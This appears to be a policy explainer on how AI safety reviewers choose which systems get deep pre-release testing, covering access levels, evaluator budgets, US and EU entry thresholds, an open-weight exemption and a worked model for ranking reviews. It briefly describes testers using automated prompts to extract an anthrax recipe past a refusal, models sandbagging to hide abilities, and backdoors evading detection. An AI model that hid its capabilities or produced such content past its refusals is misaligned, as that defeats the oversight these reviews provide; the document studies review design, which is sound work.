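# Deciding which AI systems get deep safety review before release, and keeping the choice impartial

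## What deep safety review is and why it has to be rationed

Before a company releases a new AI system, experts can test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and look for holes in the safeguards against those uses. A thorough review takes weeks, few people have the skills for it, and they need access that developers do not give to ordinary customers. New and updated systems come out faster than these reviewers can examine them at that depth, so somebody has to decide on an allocation, meaning which systems get a thorough review, in what order, and how far each review goes.

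In a deep review, experts spend weeks testing one system, with more access than ordinary users have, and their results inform the decision whether to release it. Screening takes much less work. A reviewer runs quick tests on many systems, or asks their developers a few questions, to find out which systems need a deep review.

A quick screen can miss dangers that a deep review finds. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, and a screener who stopped there would have passed the system. The experts then ran their own algorithm, which sent the chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

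Low-budget tests also tend to understate what a model can do. The institute warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers risk underestimating a model's capabilities when they test it on a small computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). So the effort saved by screening comes partly from not examining some dangerous systems that appear safe.

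### What makes a review deep

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what reviewers need, which it divides into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, a reviewer sends the model questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The reviewer may still get much more access than a customer, because the developer may provide a version without refusal training or switch off the filters that block harmful requests. Reviewers want this because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines to explain a cyberattack, they need a version that answers to find out whether it could carry one out. The US government's testing centre frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI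 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. The reviewer then has to test the safeguards separately, by trying to break them.

Grey-box access gives the reviewer partial access to a model's inner workings. The reviewer might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, where a black-box tester would have to draw a great many samples. The reviewer might also train the model further on chosen data to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. White-box access includes the model's internal activity and the signals that drive its training. Writing in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues consider this the best way to find hidden abilities and sandbagging, where a model underperforms in a test and so conceals what it can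 do. The supporting evidence comes from models whose inner workings are public. At that time, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

Developers can help reviewers decide where to look by sharing information such as the dangerous topics in the training data, the tools the finished product will have, and their own test results. They are reluctant to share it. OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an attestation gives an evaluator much less than access to the results would. The New York Times reported that researchers at the UK institute do not learn how the leading models were trained.

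Evaluators get much less time in practice than the written standard calls for. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious faults, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

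The paper combines the three ingredients into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, list and performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
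| AL2 | Further training on the reviewer's data, word probabilities, responses of the filters | Tool and sampling settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Internal activity and training signals, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

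Evaluators had a week with Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even the lowest level calls for. The paper draws on public information, so private arrangements may be better than this suggests. It also expresses doubt that a developer can make up for a shortage of one ingredient with plenty of another. For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) is very hard to find from the outside, even with the complete training data, and a reviewer with only a week will not get through a thick file of internal reports.

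### Who does the reviewing

Developers' own teams have the model from the start and full access to its internals, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

The other organisations in the field are outside evaluators, which test systems they did not build. Some are government institutes, and others are private or non-profit bodies such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that companies pick. "Entirely" seems too strong given the work of the government institutes, but they also depend on developers' cooperation.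 The British one has no regulatory power, and the leading AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms whose work they promote, or drop them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out.

The American institute changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That amount has not changed for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent head.

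The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. That is roughly $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller ratio of UK to US funding, almost six to one, mostly because it credits the American centre, CAISI, with about $15 million this year by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also puts the British staff at more than three times the American, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people. The gap is likely to grow, since in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* promised the UK institute an additional £120 million.

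Output is harder to compare. The UK institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025), or about fifteen a year since it was founded in November 2023. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, some of them on unreleased models. One model may account for several evaluations, and neither figure shows whether a test took a month or an afternoon. Even if every evaluation covered a different model in depth, these are small numbers for an industry in which several developers release new versions every few months.

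More money would help up to a point, but qualified people are also scarce. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give the American centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Below the senior leaders, pay at the UK institute stops at £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the people who can test these systems can easily earn more elsewhere.

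Deep review also takes up the developer's capacity. Its staff have to set up secure access and supervise the outsiders, and the release may have to wait. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change a good deal during a 20-day review, so the version that ships may not be the one the evaluators examined. Outside evaluators therefore get little time partly because of release schedules and partly because of thin staffing, and a bigger budget for the institutes would not by itself give them more.

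### Conflicts of interest and favouritism

When reviews are scarce, it matters who decides which systems get them. A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bend the judgement of someone who ranks, chooses or reviews systems, whether or not it does. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, had been an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. He sold the stake after he joined. He called the sale "expensive", as Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Holding the shares was a conflict of interest regardless of whether he had gone easy on Anthropic or ever would have.

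Favouritism is the act of treating a system more leniently or generously because of who made it rather than because of its risk. It does not require a financial stake, because an official might just trust a familiar company or dislike one.

Treating a developer leniently may mean sparing it a deep review, while treating it generously may mean giving it one, because a review is a burden in some circumstances and a benefit in others. Transformer reported that the Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government's testers were only peripherally involved in that decision, but it showed developers that official scrutiny can hold up a release. Published findings can also hurt a developer. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, and any customer or competitor can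 read them. A developer with a launch date to meet therefore has reason to hope that reviewers choose another developer's system.

Yet the same companies often want to be reviewed. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic then had a government laboratory's test results to set beside its own striking claim about the model. Early access also brings free expert help, since the institute tells the developer about the security weaknesses it finds so that they can be fixed. A small company that is never reviewed gets neither the help nor the credibility.

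A developer may also want a rival's product examined. The American centre tests foreign models, and NIST lists among its work an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and that anyone can download and run. American companies compete with such models for customers, and would benefit considerably from a government report of serious faults in one of them. That incentive doesn't imply that a competitor asked for the test, since the centre has its own reasons to study a capable foreign model. But a company that urges closer scrutiny of a rival may be both self-interested and right about the risk, so whoever allocates reviews has to assess the risk without being swayed by the company's interest.

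### The two errors

An allocation of reviews can leave a dangerous system unexamined or use weeks of expert time on a harmless one. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty systems are due for release, two of them are dangerous, and reviewers can examine five. If they choose the five at random, they examine both dangerous systems about 5 percent of the time and miss both about 55 percent of the time. If they knew in advance which systems were dangerous, they would examine both and still use the other three reviews on harmless systems. Some effort on harmless systems is therefore unavoidable, but it does damage when it takes the place of a review that would have found a danger.

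The errors also differ in how people discover them. If nobody examines a dangerous system, misuse or an accident may reveal the danger after release. A wasted review ends in a clean report, which outsiders cannot tell from a clean report on a dangerous system whose danger the reviewers missed. Deeper access and more time make a clean report more credible, but a fixed staff can then review fewer systems. A team that spends the EU code's 20 business days on each system will review about a quarter as many as a team that spends a week on each.

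## Setting the entry rule: which systems are considered at all

The entry rule determines which systems are candidates for deep review. In the earlier example, reviewers could examine five of twenty systems, but someone had already chosen those twenty. If a dangerous system isn't on the list, even a good ranking can't select it for review. Keeping a system off the list is also the least noticeable way for a developer to avoid review.

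Lawmakers and officials have based entry rules on training compute, measured capability, the developer's size, the system's reach, changes to an earlier model, and an official's decision. Most rules combine several of these criteria, and their consequences differ. The US federal rule, in Section 3 of the executive order of 2 June 2026 (the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)), gives the government a chance to examine a model before release, while the European and US state laws impose duties on the developer.

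| Law | Entry test | Who supplies the figure or decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute, or designation | The provider notifies, the European Commission decides | The provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and the EU's AI Office may test it |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | A public report at release, plus a published safety framework from the larger companies |
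| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | The same compute and revenue figures | The developer | Similar publication duties and incident reports |
| US order, Section 3 | A classified threshold of cyber capability | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

Both state laws in the table require developers to publish material that can help outsiders decide where to look, but neither requires them to submit a model to a government tester. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315. Congress could replace state laws with a single federal rule, but the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of advanced AI, may not do that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's sponsor is reworking it to override only less stringent state laws. Developers might then still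 have to check several definitions.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while a developer trains a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 8 trillion tokens it comes to 9.6 × 10^24. The EU's threshold falls between these two models, though nobody would expect them to differ much in what they can do.

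Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. Companies budget for computing before they start training, so they can often give notice before the model exists. A compute threshold therefore gives reviewers more time to plan than any other kind of entry rule.

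The provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the presumption still applies. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation as the technology changes.

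The developer supplies the compute figure. Commission guidelines of July 2025 let the developer estimate it by any method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may be above the threshold. Outsiders can roughly check the figure if they know how many chips the developer ran, how fast and for how long, but developers seldom publish all of that.

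California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Otherwise, a company could stop the original run just below the threshold and call the rest of the training something else.

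A rule based on training compute can leave out the more capable of two models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was more capable on most tests. Epoch's explanation is that extra training on a smaller base model, particularly in step-by-step reasoning, improved GPT-5 more than a bigger base model would have. OpenAI has not published either compute figure. If the estimate is right, any threshold between the two figures would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

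Both models very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU's rule would still have covered both. Epoch also expected the dip in compute to be temporary, because OpenAI was still building larger data centres. But the estimate is evidence against using compute to rank models near the frontier, and against any threshold set so high that only a few models cross it.

Developers can stay just under a compute threshold in several ways. They can train on somewhat less text, as in the example above. They can let the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which improves its performance without adding to training compute. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with relatively little computing. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered distillation by counting a model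 distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The recitals of the EU act partly cover it by counting the computing a provider uses to generate synthetic training data.

### Measured capability

A capability rule avoids the GPT-5 problem because it depends on test results. Capability is the main test in the EU act, and compute only creates a presumption of high capability. Article 51 refers to evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and the act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. In the United States, the order of June 2026 relies on capability alone. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a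 "covered frontier model".

This approach also has support in Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Texas Republican Nate Moran, defines the models it covers by capability. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi calls this "tricky but in theory great".

A test covers only the dangers its designers chose. The American benchmark measures hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would stay below the threshold. The anthrax recipe that British testers extracted from a chatbot would not have affected whether that chatbot was considered for review.

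The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Low-budget tests understate what models can do, so a developer that supplies its own scores could avoid review without falsifying anything, by running few attempts, giving the model poor tools or leaving its refusals switched on. Government testing removes that temptation, but then the government has to run the entry test on every plausible candidate to decide which ones get deep review. For a hard-to-measure ability, the entry test may take much of the expert time that the rule was supposed to save.

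Another problem with relative standards, such as the EU's "most advanced" models, is that they move whenever someone releases a better model. A system that could break into hospital networks last year can still do so this year, even if rivals have overtaken it. One reasonable defence of a moving standard is that defenders also get better tools and patch the weaknesses that older models find. This holds fairly well for software but rather poorly for biology, where nobody can issue a patch.

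### The developer's size

Unlike compute and capability, revenue is a property of the company rather than the model. California's SB 53 applies to every developer that trains or starts to train a frontier model, but it puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's 2025 bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but the amended law uses California's revenue figure.

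The company's accountants supply the revenue figure, and in a large company auditors have usually checked it. Tax authorities and investors rely on the same accounts, so understating revenue carries risks unrelated to AI. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a company from escaping the rule by putting its model into a subsidiary with no sales.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything. Because California looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales take off in January stays out of the higher tier until the next January. A company that gives its model away may never reach the threshold. Lawmakers accept these gaps to spare small companies the paperwork, which is a defensible aim but unrelated to how dangerous a system is. A revenue threshold also treats developers differently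 because of who they are, even if the rule names nobody. It may exclude a small developer that wants the credibility of a review.

### Reach

A fault in a widely used system can harm more people, so Annex XIII of the EU act, which lists the criteria for designating a model, includes the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the internal market. The annex presumes a high impact when a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Reaching that figure does not automatically mean the model is designated. Market impact and the number of end-users are two of seven criteria, and the other five are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and results on capability tests.

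The user figures come from the provider's own customer records, which don't exist for an unreleased model, so officials have to use the audience of the developer's previous model or a forecast. Both favour newcomers. A developer that posts a model's files for anyone to download has no record of who runs them. A company that sells through resellers could report a few large customers and leave out the thousands of businesses those resellers supply. Even an accurate count is a poor measure of the risk from hacking or weapons, because a single capable user may be enough to cause harm.

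### Changes to an earlier model

Developers release many updates between new models, and other companies adapt models they did not build. Counting every change as a new system would give reviewers more systems than they could review, but if changes never counted, a developer could get a weaker version reviewed and then release a stronger one.

In California, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the developer initially decides which modifications are substantial. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model becomes responsible for the result as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the original figure is unknown,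 the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP.

This fraction is simple to apply but very high. Someone with the weights of an open model can train away its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the result may be more dangerous than the model that entered the review. Companies can also split a large change into several small ones. SB 53 limits that for a developer's own models by counting later training toward the compute total. This rule doesn't cover new tools or a longer reasoning budget, which can change what a system does without any training.

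### Designation by an official

Numerical thresholds will miss some dangerous systems, so both the EU and the United States let an official decide to include other systems, though in very different ways.

The Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold if, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII, its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts created by the act. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons, but the Commission makes the decision. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and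 must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so competitors can see which models are missing.

Under the American order, the Director of the NSA determines which models are covered frontier models, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others from the Department of War. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. In the order's text, the period ends at this release to partners, which comes before the public release that press accounts often give as the endpoint.

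The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under it to challenge its own designation or a rival's lack of one. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can avoid it by not taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies need not disclose whether they took part, although OpenAI has said that it submitted its Astra model.

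Skipping the review may be riskier than the text suggests. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that industry executives consider it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns surface afterwards. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in the title of an analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

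The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August 2026 and showed it to companies on 4 August, but has not published it. People briefed on it gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a definition that differs from the order's. They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the last two criteria are not clearly defined. Ramkumar's sources expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to have to work with the government, while SpaceX and Meta might not. That may be a fair guess about whose models were strongest at the time, but a vague test lets an official include one company, exclude another with similar products, and give a plausible reason for each decision.

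### The open-weight exemption

The closed-source condition leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and alter. Section 3 of the order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The framework introduced that distinction and, according to Axios, also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO. The exemption also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Neither the EU act nor SB 53 has such an exemption. The EU act excuses open-source providers from some paperwork, but not if their model has systemic risk.

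The case for exempting open models rests mostly on their having been less capable than the best closed ones. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that experts place them only months behind, but a rule aimed at the most capable systems would still have excluded most of them. A separate exemption is therefore unnecessary while open models trail and harmful once one catches up, because it removes from review a model whose release nobody can undo. The developer of a closed model can add filters later or withdraw it, whereas downstream users of an open model can modify or remove its safeguards, and copies stay in circulation. The government can test an open model without anyone's permission, as the American centre did with GLM-5.2, but only after release unless the developer cooperates.

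The administration began to reconsider the exemption almost at once. On 5 August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry the day before that they were considering whether to include open models. On 13 August, WIRED reported a firmer plan, which PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes as a possible reversal or softening of the exemption. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report, a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched the frontier capability of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

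On the public evidence, open-weight models are still exempt, though officials have reportedly said in private that the exemption will end when an open model becomes capable enough. The White House does not appear to have announced any change since, and in mid-October Conner still listed which models the framework covers among the questions its secrecy leaves open. Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can check whether the text has changed. Open-source developers have particular reason to mind, because the administration largely left them out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

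It is also unclear whom the exemption favours. It spares developers of open models a delay, and Nvidia is a leading American developer of them. Nvidia's chief executive met the president and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing, Mitchell reported, though nothing in her account shows that the meetings influenced the rule. But some officials feared the exemption would hurt open models, according to 凤凰网科技. If only closed models can get official approval, business customers may avoid open ones even when they are cheaper, and American companies may lose interest in building them. The same officials recognised that a test of up to 30 days could hold back open models too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both kinds. His company sells closed models, so that rule would burden its competitors, but it would also cover open models, which nobody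 can recall after release.

### Which rules leave least room for favouring a developer

Revenue and compute thresholds leave officials the least room for bias. Once a legislature has fixed the number, an official who likes or dislikes a company has little to decide, and anyone with the company's figures can repeat the test. Compute is the better choice because revenue, though easier to verify, is almost useless for judging danger. But a compute threshold can miss models that should be reviewed, as GPT-5 illustrates. A lower threshold misses fewer of them but brings in more harmless models.

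A fixed number doesn't remove all favouritism, because somebody has to choose it. Lawmakers who know roughly what each company earns or trains can set the threshold just above a company they want to spare. But they have to do it in the open, and the threshold then also applies to companies that didn't exist when they set it. Under the American framework's reported terms, "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk", someone has to decide again where the line falls for every model.

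Measuring capability is more accurate where good tests exist. It is also fairly resistant to favouritism if the government runs the same tests on every system with the same effort, which takes a lot of expert time. Letting an official designate systems can catch those that would fall outside every numerical measure, but it leaves the most room for favouritism, especially when the criteria are vague, the decision is secret and nobody can appeal.

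These weaknesses suggest a rule that automatically includes systems above a low compute threshold and lets officials add others for written reasons, but not excuse any. Officials could still single out a company, but could not quietly exempt one. The EU's rules come closest, but differ in two ways. The Commission can accept a provider's rebuttal, which again allows leniency, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes in more models every year as computing gets cheaper. A rule like that will produce a list far longer than any institute can review in depth.

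## Ranking eligible systems when there is not enough capacity

When more systems are eligible than reviewers can handle, the reviewers have to rank them. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, stated its grounds for ranking systems in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers.

### The UK institute's criteria

The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It planned to choose models by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and "expected accessibility" (how easily people could get the system). It described these inputs as proxies and intended to develop more rigorous estimates.

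Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* restated the criteria more narrowly. In its first year, the institute had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capability, and training compute was one way to identify them. The institute acknowledged that this approach "could miss other systems that may pose risk" and again said it would develop a better method.

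The AI Security Institute's 2024 criteria for choosing models are probably still the latest public version, though the institute may well use something better in private. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, explains how the institute chooses areas of research but not how it chooses models. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's posts up to 26 October 2026, and no title or summary there announces new selection criteria.

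Outsiders have little chance of working out how the UK's AI Security Institute ranks models. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can exploit them, and the government rarely says which models it tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). A month later he gave the same answer about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security reasons (Narayan (2026), in *Grok*). But in July he told Parliament that the institute already gets early access to recent core models from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing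 Amid Agent Security Incidents*. That access is voluntary, so the institute may rank a model highly and still not get it before release.

Its published results give some clues. In 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing models that far behind is hard to justify under the October 2024 wording, but it fits the earlier criterion of accessibility, because anyone can download them.

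Neither version assigns weights to its criteria. If one developer keeps an enormous model behind strict access controls and another plans to give away a smaller one, the first model ranks higher on compute and the second on accessibility. An official could put either first and cite the published criteria. To settle the order, reviewers need a common measure of what each review would achieve.

### Putting a value on a review

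A review prevents harm if the system has a serious problem that nobody knows about, the reviewers find it, and the developer then changes the release. The expected benefit is therefore

value of a review = p × H × d × a

where

- p is the chance that the system has a serious unknown problem,
- H is the harm if the developer releases it with that problem,
- d is the chance that a review finds the problem, if there is one,
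- a is the chance that the finding changes the release.

H can be on any scale, as long as the same scale is used for every system. The review effort, c, is measured in reviewer-weeks, where one reviewer-week is one expert working for a week.

The UK criteria cover roughly half of this. Training compute is a rough guide to p, and accessibility affects H. The criteria don't cover how likely a review is to find the problem, how much staff time it would take, or a. The developer largely determines a, because the institute gives feedback but takes no responsibility for release decisions.

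Suppose a team has 12 reviewer-weeks and four candidates, which would take 22 weeks to review in full. All the figures are invented.

| System | p | H | d | a | Value | Weeks | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new flagship model | 0.20 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 8 | 1.20 |
| B, open-weight model | 0.10 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 6 | 1.35 |
| C, small variant of an older model | 0.03 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 4 | 0.29 |
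| D, agent product | 0.15 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.78 | 4 | 0.95 |

The best combination is A and D, which together take exactly 12 weeks and are worth 13.38. Choosing systems in order of value per week would miss it. The team would take B first, find that A no longer fits into the remaining six weeks, and take D, for a total of 11.88 with two weeks unused. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Four systems have only sixteen possible combinations, so a person can check them all, and a computer can do the same for a much longer list.

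The formula leaves out some benefits. The UK institute also tests models to keep the government informed about what AI can do, which is useful even if the developer ignores the findings. It tests public systems to get baselines, because its results for new models would be hard to interpret without them. These are good reasons to review a system that the formula ranks low, but an official could use them to justify almost any choice. The official should therefore estimate how large these benefits are before seeing which developer would gain from the decision.

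### How a biased estimate changes the choice

The team needs p before the review, when the developer knows far more about the system than anyone else. Suppose A's developer reports 0.16 instead of 0.20. The value of reviewing A falls to 7.68, and the total for A and D falls to 11.46. That is less than the 11.88 for B and D, so the team reviews B instead of A. This happens whenever the reported p for A is below 8.1 ÷ 48, or about 0.169.

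The maker has lowered its estimate by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16. Two competent experts could easily differ by more than that about an unreleased model, since they have few comparable cases to learn from. An outsider who saw the 0.16 couldn't tell whether the maker believed it or had deliberately lowered it.

If the true figure is 0.20, the mistake reduces the value of the team's work by about 11 percent, from 13.38 to 11.88. The effect on A's maker is much bigger, because its flagship avoids review. This makes favouritism at the margin hard to prove. An official who wanted to spare A could choose B and D, and almost anyone who checked the choice would find it reasonable.

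The maker can also get A dropped without changing p. Each of these changes would be enough if the other figures stayed the same.

| Input for A | Original figure | A drops out | How its maker could bring this about |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, harm | 100 | below about 84 | Promise a limited release, then widen it |
| d, chance of finding the problem | 0.6 | below about 0.51 | Refuse deeper access to the model |
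| a, chance that a finding changes the release | 0.8 | below about 0.68 | Make clear that the launch date is fixed |
| c, weeks of work | 8 | above 8 | Be slow to set up access |

The d and a terms lower the ranking of a system whose developer refuses access or ignores findings, because a review of it would be less useful. A team that follows the formula strictly will therefore review cooperative developers more often. That is a sensible use of scarce time in the short run, but it gives every developer a reason to be difficult. The team can avoid this by assuming the same d and a for all systems of one type, and by reporting refusals publicly instead of quietly moving on to the next system.

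It also helps if the same people estimate p for every system, using the same evidence, and test a range of values. If A stays in the best set whether p is 0.12 or 0.30, they don't need to agree on an exact value. In this example the choice changes within that range, so the team should treat it as a near tie and either settle it by a rule adopted beforehand or gather more evidence.

Extra capacity would help more than a better estimate here. With 14 reviewer-weeks, the team could review both A and B, for a total of 17.7. A's maker would then have to get the estimate of p down to about 0.10, half its original level, before A dropped out. Borrowing two reviewer-weeks from another institute might be a better response to a disputed estimate than arguing about it at length.

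### Screening before deep review

Screening replaces some of the guesswork about p with evidence. In October 2024, the UK institute described three tiers of testing, which it called a pilot and a work in progress.

| Tier | What testers do | How long it takes | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting | A need to spot possible concerns quickly |
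| Standard | Tailored attempts to bring out the model's abilities, new attack methods, some expert testing | One to two weeks | Signs of a relevant increase in capability over the previous best models |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do harmful tasks | Several weeks | A significant jump in capability, or worrying results at the standard tier |

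A model qualifies for the standard tier if it shows an increase over earlier models. Read literally, this rule excludes an open-weight model that only equals an already dangerous closed one, though the open-weight model might be more dangerous because users can remove its safeguards. The institute also says that "concerning or surprising findings" lead to more intensive tests, so testers could still include such a model.

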